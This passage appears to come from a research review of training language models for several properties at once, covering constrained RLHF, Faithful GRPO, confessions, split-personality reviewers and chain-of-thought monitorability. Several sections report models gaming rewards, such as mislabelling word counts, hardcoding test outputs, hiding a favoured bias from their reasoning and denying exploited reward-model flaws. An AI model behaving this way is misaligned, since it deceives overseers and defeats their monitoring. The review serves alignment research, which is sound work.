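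*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the model. One version of its method samples several responses and picks the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. In the paper's analysis, average harm never increases as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find a $\lambda$ that meets the harm limit. Because the model stays fixed, the policy and multiplier cannot keep shifting in response to each other, but the limit still applies only to average harm.

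### Stopping before a reward misleads

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints against reward hacking. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged overall quality by averaging several other automatic measures in place of human ratings.

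Moskovitz and colleagues found that as training raised either reward, quality first improved and then declined. They call the reward level at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, their proxy points when considered together differed from those for each reward separately.

Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Because the multipliers could be negative, the method pushed a reward back down when it overshot its target. It produced better replies than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A variant that maximised both rewards while also capping them was less stable and performed worse.

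The method needs some access to the true goal, because finding the proxy points requires measuring quality directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted it to a single learned reward model, and again found the proxy point by comparing that model with a more trusted reward model.

### Setting a minimum for consistency

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on spatial questions, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The paper calls reasoning "faithful" if it agrees with the answer and describes the image accurately, but does not test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

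Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. They first trained it on about 45,000 reasoning examples from a larger model, then applied reinforcement learning on about 49,000 questions, with five responses per question. The task reward weighted correct answers and correct formatting equally. Three other scores each had to meet a minimum average.

| Score | How it works | Minimum | Responses counted |
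|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A judge that sees only text gives 1 if the answer follows from the reasoning and 0 if not | 0.95 | Right answers |
| Semantic grounding | A judge that sees the image checks each sentence that describes it, and the score is the share that are accurate | 0.95 | Right answers |
| Spatial grounding | A program measures how well the regions the model marks in the image match labelled ones | 0.70 | Questions with labelled regions |

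The main text gives 0.70 for spatial grounding, but the appendix lists 0.65.

The method normalises each score separately within the group, weights the three constrained scores by their multipliers and adds them to the normalised task reward. Each multiplier starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 5. After each batch, it changes by 0.05 times the gap between the minimum and the average score of the responses that count. If 74% of the right answers in a batch were consistent, the consistency multiplier would become

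$$1+0.05\times(0.95-0.74)=1.0105.$$

At that rate, the multiplier would take about 95 updates to double. It would fall even more slowly, because a perfect consistency score lowers it by 0.0025 per update.

### Higher accuracy and far fewer contradictions

Kancheti and colleagues used seven sets of spatial questions to compare this method with training on the task reward alone. The table gives averages for the seven-billion-parameter model.

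| Measure | Task reward only | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent responses | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Accurate sentences about the image | 72.7% | 86.0% |

The abstract gives the first inconsistency figure as 24.5%, but the body and tables give 26.1%. The reduction is very large with either figure.

Under the task reward alone, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 training steps, but inconsistency also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. Zhao and colleagues found the same slow decline in consistency. With the constraints, inconsistency stayed near or below its starting level throughout training and ended lower, so consistency improved along with accuracy.

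The consistency minimum applied only to right answers, but the model became consistent on wrong ones too. About 33% of its answers were wrong. Even if every inconsistent response had a wrong answer, only about 5% of wrong answers would contradict their reasoning. This makes it easier for a reader to find the mistakes behind wrong answers.

Grounding improved, but only 86% of sentences on the test questions were accurate, below the required 95%. On MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from several viewpoints, only 60.1% were accurate, up from 37.3% without constraints. The shortfall shows that a minimum enforced in training may not hold elsewhere. The constraint may still have been met in training, because the tests used new questions, a different judge and wrong answers as well as right ones.

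The gain in accuracy is less certain. More than half of it came from MindCube, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the seven tests. For a three-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, and accuracy fell slightly on three tests. Kancheti and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs.

The consistency judges are another source of uncertainty, because the paper does not compare either judge's verdicts with human labels. A Qwen3 model judged consistency during training and GPT-5.4 judged it during testing, so the improvement does not depend on the training judge's verdicts. The near-perfect agreement reported in the paper's appendix is for a different model, which checks final answers against the answer key.

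### What did the work

Kancheti and colleagues also trained versions that combined the scores differently.

| Training method | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Rewards added, then normalised | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Rewards multiplied, then normalised | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalised separately, consistency constraint only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Normalised separately, all three scores, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
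| Normalised separately, all three scores, adjusted multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Most of the benefit came from fixed multipliers, which do not enforce the minimums, so enforcement cannot explain it. Kancheti and colleagues call separate normalisation the primary driver. The accuracy results fit that explanation, since the fixed version beat the added rewards by 1.3 points and adjusting the multipliers gained another 0.8. The consistency results fit it less well, because adding the rewards had already removed 22 of the 25 points of inconsistency that the fixed version removed.

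The comparison is also imperfect because the fixed version included a semantic grounding score that the added reward left out, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from that score. The emphasis on normalisation does fit the analysis by Girgis and colleagues, in which, if responses rarely differ on a property, adding the rewards first gives that property less weight than its multiplier specifies.

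Even after normalising each score separately, a score contributes nothing when all the responses in a group receive the same value. Separate normalisation therefore does not solve every problem that Kancheti and colleagues attribute to normalising the total.

Adjusting the multipliers made consistency slightly worse, as a constraint should once a model exceeds its minimum. The model trained with fixed multipliers was already 98.9% consistent on the test questions, well above the 95% minimum. Lowering the consistency multiplier would give accuracy more influence. Inconsistency is the only measure of reasoning quality reported for the fixed version, so it is unknown whether adjusting the multipliers improved grounding.

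Multiplying the rewards did worse than adding them on both measures. The multiplied version used

$$R=0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}}\,r_{\text{consistency}}+0.5\,r_{\text{format}}\,r_{\text{spatial}}.$$

A right answer with contradictory reasoning gets nothing from the first term. If no response in a group is both right and consistent, only the second term can distinguish between them, and normalising turns even small differences in the marked regions into full-sized advantages. When the rewards are added instead, a right answer still gets a third of the total, so the model can still learn accuracy from the group. This may explain part of the gap, but Kancheti and colleagues did not test it. Zhao and colleagues improved consistency by multiplying accuracy and consistency without a spatial term, so multiplication may not be the main problem.

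### Why only right answers count

Without the restriction to right answers, a model could meet the consistency minimum by giving wrong answers that follow from its reasoning. Suppose that, in a group of five responses, two are right and consistent, one is right but contradicts its reasoning, and two are wrong but consistent. The table gives their combined advantages from accuracy and consistency when the multiplier is 1. The paper does not specify how wrong answers enter the consistency normalisation, so the last two rows show two possible ways of excluding them.

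| Consistency score for wrong answers | Right, consistent | Right, contradictory | Wrong, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored normally | +1.32 | −1.18 | −0.72 |
| Set to zero | +2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| Left out of the calculation | +1.52 | −0.60 | −1.22 |

If wrong answers are scored normally, training discourages the right but contradictory answer more than the wrong ones. If the multiplier, which can go up to 5, is above about 2.45, training would even reinforce the wrong answers. Under either exclusion, training still discourages wrong answers most.

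In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues' constrained baseline required a minimum share of short responses. Short wrong guesses counted towards it, so the model collapsed into guessing. *Faithful GRPO* excluded wrong answers from its consistency minimum and avoided this collapse, but other differences could also explain why. Its model answered 57.7% of questions correctly before reinforcement learning, whereas Li and colleagues' Qwen3-4B solved 7.6% of its mathematics problems with four attempts at each. *Faithful GRPO* also normalised each score separately. Kancheti and colleagues report no run in which wrong answers counted towards the consistency minimum, so whether excluding them matters is still untested.

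### Reasoning and action in driving models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a road scene, write their reasoning and plan a path for the car. They checked five links, such as whether the description matched the scene and whether the planned path matched the stated reason for it. They call agreement across these links behavioural faithfulness, which is a form of consistency. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still choose its path in a way its written reasoning doesn't describe.

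The paper formulates the problem as a constrained one with a minimum for each link. But the researchers kept the multipliers fixed in the experiments and left adjusting them to future work. The results are therefore evidence for using a weighted consistency reward, but not for enforcing minimums.

The consistency reward came from a small model that Foutter and colleagues trained on verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

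| Training | Path error | Outputs passing all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path reward only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Path and consistency rewards | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Adding the consistency reward made many more outputs consistent but raised path error by about 4%. Training for the main task alone had already improved consistency, unlike in *Faithful GRPO*, so accuracy-only rewards do not always reduce it. Even the best model failed at least one check on 38.6% of outputs. The reward model had learned from Gemini's judgments, including its mistakes, and Gemini also judged the test outputs, so the improvement may partly reflect those mistakes.

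Foutter and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether consistency helps in unusual situations. They used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with the consistency reward both recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained with only the path reward. This difference is too small to establish a benefit.

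### Misleading input and longer training

None of these experiments tested whether constraints preserve robustness to misleading text. The hazards were the closest thing to such a test, but they were real features of the altered images, so a model that relied on the images would respond correctly.

The constraints in *Faithful GRPO* would probably not stop a model from copying captions, the shortcut that appeared in Zhao and colleagues' combined run. Copying a true caption would still score well on accuracy, consistency and semantic grounding. If the caption was false, the copied answer would be wrong, so the minimums for consistency and semantic grounding would not count it. Only the accuracy reward would discourage copying, as in the original run. A separate minimum for accuracy on questions with false captions would target the problem directly, but Kancheti and colleagues did not train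 with such questions.

They report inconsistency only for their largest model, which had seven billion parameters. Larger models may have less to gain, since the closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested were already more consistent than the open ones.

Longer training could also change the result. If consistency on right answers stayed at 98.3% during training, the consistency multiplier would fall from 1 to 0 in about 600 updates. The reward for consistency would then stop until the average dropped below 95%. After that, the multiplier would recover slowly, rising by only 0.0025 per update at 90% consistency. A run of about 1,000 steps could end before a decline in consistency became visible.

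## Is it better to train for the properties separately?

Most of the methods so far combine several rewards into one update to one model, which writes one response. Developers can instead keep the rewards apart by training in stages, training several models or asking for a second output. Separating the rewards usually reduced the conflict in the experiments below. But with most of these methods, training for one property can still damage another because both depend on something shared, often the model's parameters. None of the experiments tested robustness and reasoning consistency together.

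### Rewarding reasoning that other models can finish

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues trained a model, the speaker, to write reasoning that other models could follow. A program cuts the speaker's reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models, the listeners, each continue all three partial versions to an answer, without seeing the speaker's. If $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer from version $j$, the speaker earns

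$$r_{\text{match}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=a].$$

This counts the matches, so the maximum is 9. It makes no difference whether the answer is right.

A speaker could easily earn this reward by stating its answer in the opening lines for the listeners to copy. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested how much of its reasoning the model needed by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. On three of four benchmarks, the model needed more of its reasoning than before training, which suggests that it had not learned this shortcut.

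The researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 reasoning questions. To measure faithfulness, they added a hint to each test question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint. The table shows Qwen3-14B's averages over the four benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers that cited the hint |
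|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both rewards added | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Listener agreement, then correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Each reward improved the property it targeted and harmed the other. Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model worse on both properties than before training. During this combined run, the agreement reward rose more slowly than it did alone, and the correctness reward stalled.

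Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the rewards for correctness and agreement conflict, but their weighting may be part of the cause. They describe the rewards as equal, yet in their formula a right answer adds 3, while agreement can add up to 9. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach would earn 9, and a right answer that five reach would earn 8. The combined run also used ordinary GRPO, which normalises the total reward. Weighting correctness more heavily or normalising each reward separately might have prevented the stall.

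The choice of listeners mattered too. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, most of the gain in citing hints disappeared. With one listener picked at random, accuracy fell below its starting level on both benchmarks in that comparison.

### Teaching the answers afterwards

Their solution, REMUL, trains in two stages. The first uses GRPO with the agreement reward alone. The second uses supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights that they then merge into the model. The loss in this stage is

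$$-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the positions of the answer's tokens. The loss ignores how well the model predicts the reasoning.

As the last row of the table shows, the second stage raised accuracy by about five points and lowered the rate of citing hints by 1.5 points. The model therefore forgot a little of what it had learned in the first stage. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose by 1.8 points and hint citing by 2.5. Phi-4 gained 1.5 points in accuracy and 2.5 in hint citing. These gains are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 120 and 202 questions, so a two-point gain in accuracy there means two to four more right answers.

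The training data also affected the balance between the properties. Qwen3-14B reached 83.0% accuracy on FOLIO, one of the four benchmarks, when it was trained on FOLIO questions, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the usual questions. But the FOLIO-trained model cited hints in 61.3% of cases, down from 63.0% before any training.

Computing the loss only on the answer does not guarantee consistency. If the reasoning in a training example leads to the wrong answer, training teaches the model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. The adapter can also change how the model reasons, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The evaluation results do not include how often answers contradicted the reasoning.

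Another of their tests suggests that REMUL training could make a model more faithful but also easier to mislead. When they inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning, the mistakes affected its answers more after REMUL than before. They count this as an improvement in faithfulness, but an overseer who cares about robustness would want the model to correct the mistakes, as with the planted flaws in *RFEval*.

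### Averaging separately trained models

An older approach trains a separate model for each reward. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) started from copies of one model, trained each copy on a different reward, and averaged their parameters:

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

Each model is trained on only one reward, so an easy reward cannot dominate training at the expense of a hard one. Developers can also choose $\lambda$ after training and change it without retraining. Rame and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-7B on news summaries, using one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Averaging the models gave trade-offs close to those from training a new model on each weighted sum of the rewards.

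The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as well on each property as the separate models do on average. Rame and colleagues prove that this is approximately true in a simplified case, which they consider realistic when training has not moved the models far apart.

Even then, averaging can miss a better model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Bone Soups* with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

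$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The best parameters for the first reward are $(1,1)$, and for the second $(3,-1)$. Their average, $(2,0)$, scores −2 on the first reward and −5 on the second. But $(1.6,-0.26)$ scores better on both, at about −1.95 and −4.15. The second reward is more sensitive to $y$, and simple averaging ignores this. Xie and colleagues propose training each model on a different mixture of the rewards before averaging. In this example, this comes very close to the best equal-weight compromise, but every training run then has to use both rewards.

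A merged model can also lose a property. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes averaging a fine-tuned model with the original to try to restore its visual understanding. The merged model scored lower on visual understanding than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, especially when the fine-tuned model made up a small share of the mixture.

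### One network with several output layers

The final layer of a language model turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave a model a separate final layer, or head, for each property. Their method, MAH-DPO, uses the same kind of preference training as Xu and colleagues used. A pair of responses labelled for one property trains that property's head and the layers beneath it, which all the heads share. The model can then generate text with one head or a weighted average of the heads.

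On mathematics problems, averaging the heads gave the same accuracy as training one head on all the preferences, about 72.5%. But averaging raised the share of responses that a judge found engaging from 71.6% to 87.3%.

The method helped most when the preferences conflicted. Shen and colleagues selected pairs where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed, and scored the trained models with reward models.

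| Training on conflicting preferences | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head for both | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Separate models, then averaged | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Separate heads, then averaged | 0.612 | 0.353 |

When the model had one head, contradictory labels trained the same output layer, and both scores fell sharply. Separate heads prevented this, but separate models did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from not pooling the labels.

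Conflicts can still arise in the shared network. In tutoring dialogues, the averaged heads were slightly less accurate than the single head (68.9% compared with 70.4%). Separate heads also do not suit reasoning consistency well, because averaging the next-token predictions of an accuracy head and a consistency head does not ensure that the final answer follows from the reasoning.

### Training a solver and a checker in turn

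A model trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this by training the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a small model called the verifier learns to distinguish right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model, the prover, is then trained to write solutions that convince the verifier, with correct solutions required in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round trains the verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions.

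Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check. After the prover was trained for correctness alone, its solutions were accurate, but people given 45 seconds for each became slower and less reliable at judging them. After it was trained with the game, people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's.

This lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. The game stops the prover from training against an unchanging judge, but it still uses one reward for both accuracy and legibility.

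Training in turns also means that each model must adapt to another that keeps changing. To limit the problem, Kirchner and colleagues restarted both models from their original parameters in every round and kept solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data. Training was still unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were equally large, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

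Kim and Lee separated the two goals more fully by training a solver only for correctness, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. With Llama-2-7B, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because models in the original game could not reason before writing their checkable solution, which Kim and Lee say may be another main cause of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

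Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer. That is weaker than reasoning consistency, and it does not require the translation to reflect how the solver found the answer. The translator must write a convincing argument for an answer the solver has already chosen.

Their reward can even encourage convincing arguments for wrong answers. Training compares four translations of each solution. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that keeps that answer gets −2 when the verifier rates it less convincing than average. When the verifier rates it more convincing than average, it gets the negative of its normalised score. In a group of four, that reward cannot fall below about −1.7, so translations rated above average always get more than those rated below, although overseers would want the opposite.

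### A separate report on the answer

OpenAI's confessions method, introduced in 2025, adds a second output without changing the main answer's reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that after the model has answered, a prompt asks it to report what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Training included a report 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

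Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. A model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search an answer for every possible one.

Barak and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write sentences with exact word counts, and the model learned to label sentences with the requested number, such as "(12)", whatever their real length. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the main answer. Yet the reports on failed answers became nearly 100% accurate, although the same weak model judged them. It is harder to say how much the report training contributed, because the paper describes no run that used this judge without that training.

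The separate reward removes the incentive to hide a fault for the sake of the main reward, but it does not correct the fault. In this experiment, the model learned both to cheat and to admit it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

They also found that models were more likely to miss a failure in their reports when it came from confusion than when it was intentional. That limits the method's use for robustness, because a model misled by a false caption may not detect its error. Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer should be easier to report, since the model can reread both.

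Reports can also include faults that a model does not have. In tests of existing models without confession training, *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of relevant answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An overseer would have to measure false admissions as well as missed faults.

Even with separate rewards, the same parameters produce the answer and the report, so training one could change the other. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Split Personality Training* by training an adapter to review answers and switching it off while the model writes them. They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. The model admitted to none of this behaviour without the adapter, but with it on, the model flagged 96.6% of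 the responses that showed the behaviour and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others.

An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 46.1% of the same responses, which suggests that the adapter drew on knowledge inside the trained model. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report results from the best of several review prompts. Because of their design, training the reviewer cannot make the main answers worse, but it also cannot make them more accurate, robust or consistent.

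## Does a higher score mean the property has improved?

Most of the failures described so far eventually show up in a plot of the scores, because one property's score falls while another's rises. But if a score measures only part of a property, that property can get worse even while every score rises throughout the run.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

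$$r_{\text{judge}}=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises the average of $B$ while real quality stays flat or falls. We cannot tell from the judge's score alone which term has grown.

### Two ways to become consistent

A model can get a consistency reward by letting its reasoning determine its answer, or by writing reasoning to fit an answer it reached in another way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model's first impression of an image is right 70% of the time and its written count is right 60% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' method gives a reward only when the answer is both right and consistent with the reasoning. A model that always follows its count would average 0.60, while one that always writes a count to fit its first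 impression would average 0.70. Both would be perfectly consistent, but these numbers suggest that training would favour the second, and an overseer could not learn from its count how it reached its answer. If the written count were more reliable than the first impression, the same reward would favour real counting.

The experiments on consistency rewards did not test whether a model relies on its reasoning or writes the reasoning to fit its answer. *Faithful GRPO* used a separate judge for evaluation, but its consistency judges compared only the reasoning with the answer, so both kinds of model would pass. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing a count in the reasoning from two to one just before the model answers. The answer should change if the model relies on its count, and stay the same if it wrote the count to fit the answer.

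### A judge kept out of training

A separate judge is still useful because models also learn to exploit the particular mistakes of the judge that trains them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and one model marked which criteria each response met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies, which had no influence on training, marked the same responses against the same criteria.

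Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous check that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising until the end or very close to it.

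Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the outside judges on 83% of medical criteria when it marked the model's answers. Checking a judge only before training can therefore overstate how reliable it will be later. A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. The outside judges rejected between 15% and 28% of its new credits, with no upward trend.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison every 20 steps and explains why the trend matters more than the size of the gap. A judge that is always lenient by the same amount shifts its whole curve upwards, but this cannot make the curve rise while a better judge's curve falls.

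A new judge that applies the same definition will share that definition's gaps. For example, a second consistency judge with the same instructions as Zhao and colleagues' judge would also pass a response that contained no reasoning. When Mahmoud and colleagues instead asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the trained one, even though training had used the stronger judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

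### A search agent whose score rose

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives a practical case. It concerns the search agent whose gated reward came up earlier, before Verma added the gate. The four-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and its total reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

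- a reward for overlap with the correct answer
- a reward for "grounding", meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating a search
- a penalty for badly formed search commands

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 and grounding reached about 88%, but the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run did not visibly collapse until about step 1,302. Verma first suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at about step 1,416.

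Four of the five parts did not depend on the answer being right. A wrong answer copied from an irrelevant passage is fully grounded, and an agent that searches once and guesses avoids most of the penalties. Accuracy also failed to distinguish two versions of the agent that Verma describes, one that used what it found and one that ignored its search tool and answered from memory. These are one developer's runs, so they show that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

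### Does training keep reasoning informative?

Monitorability is how well one model, the monitor, can detect something about another model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Several studies measure it by multiplying the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

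Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether ordinary training improves this score. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and rewarded only accuracy and format. For most tests, they added hints to the questions and had the monitor check the reasoning for signs that a hint had influenced the answer. The table shows average gains for the two models.

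| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability mostly improved early, then levelled off or slipped. The early column probably overstates the gains, because it shows the best of several checkpoints, some of which will have scored well by chance. The gains did not come from better performance. Raising the smaller model's output limit in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens made it slightly more accurate but lowered its monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

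Xiong and colleagues warn that the score could give a "false sense of monitorability". The score tended to be higher in models whose answers drew more on the prompt and less on the reasoning, as measured by attention weights. So they also changed the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The two measures mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but less reliably on general questions.

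*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it predicts the answer; complete, meaning that the prompt adds nothing to that prediction; and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. If a model wrote a count to fit its first impression, the count would meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

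In one experiment, a small model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, which is what it would get by copying every hint. It followed wrong hints more often as training went on but seldom mentioned them. In another experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned the reward by passing visible tests. They soon passed nearly all of these but only about 32% of hidden tests, because many solutions stored the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the models almost never disclosed this in their reasoning.

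Jia and colleagues then kept the reward the same but changed how training updates the model. In their most successful version, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights. To compare it with ordinary training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test questions. The two resulting models were about equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often, so measuring only accuracy and robustness would not have revealed a difference. But when the ordinarily trained model followed a wrong hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint less and less as training continued. The other model's reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of the cases where it followed one.

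In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty reward that contradicted the stated task. In a writing task with a word limit, the faulty reward went to responses that exceeded the limit. In a task that asked for a fair comparison of two equally good responses, it went to comparisons that favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In programming, it went to code that passed some tests but not all. A monitor read the task and the reasoning but not the final output.

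| Task | Exploiting outputs, correct reward | Exploiting outputs, faulty reward | Monitorability | Monitorability after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Fair comparison | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. In the comparison task, the reasoning often ended with the same scores as the final answer, so it would probably have passed a consistency check, but it rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini that had produced those scores. A more capable monitor did no better on this task because the information was missing from the text.

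The paper's title refers to degradation, but its results show low monitorability more clearly than a decline in monitorability. Before training, the models rarely did what the faulty rewards reinforced, so there was little to detect.

The remedy first has another model infer from past responses which behavior the reward favors. Half of the sampled responses are then generated with that description in the prompt, and training teaches the model to produce such responses without the description. Afterwards, the monitor caught 85% of the outputs that exploited the reward. However, the share of outputs that did so fell only from 87% to 79%, and the monitor raised more false alarms about some correctly trained models.

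Rewarding the reasoning directly can also make it less informative. Yan and Hewitt cite *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026), by Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, as evidence that this can happen when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. A consistency reward could create such a conflict in a model whose initial answers are more accurate than its written reasoning.

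These studies reach different conclusions largely because their monitors were looking for different kinds of influence. Xiong and colleagues put the influence in the prompt, so reasoning that follows the prompt closely will tend to mention it. Yan and Hewitt put it in the reward, where following the prompt closely did not reveal it. Jia and colleagues also used hints in prompts, but their arithmetic training rewarded copying the hints without mentioning them. The decline they found during mathematics training broadly matches the late loss in the table above. The gains that Xiong and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about a run whose reward has unnoticed faults.

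### More judges, the same mistakes

Using several judges seems an obvious safeguard, but it helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a consistency judge does. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

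$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

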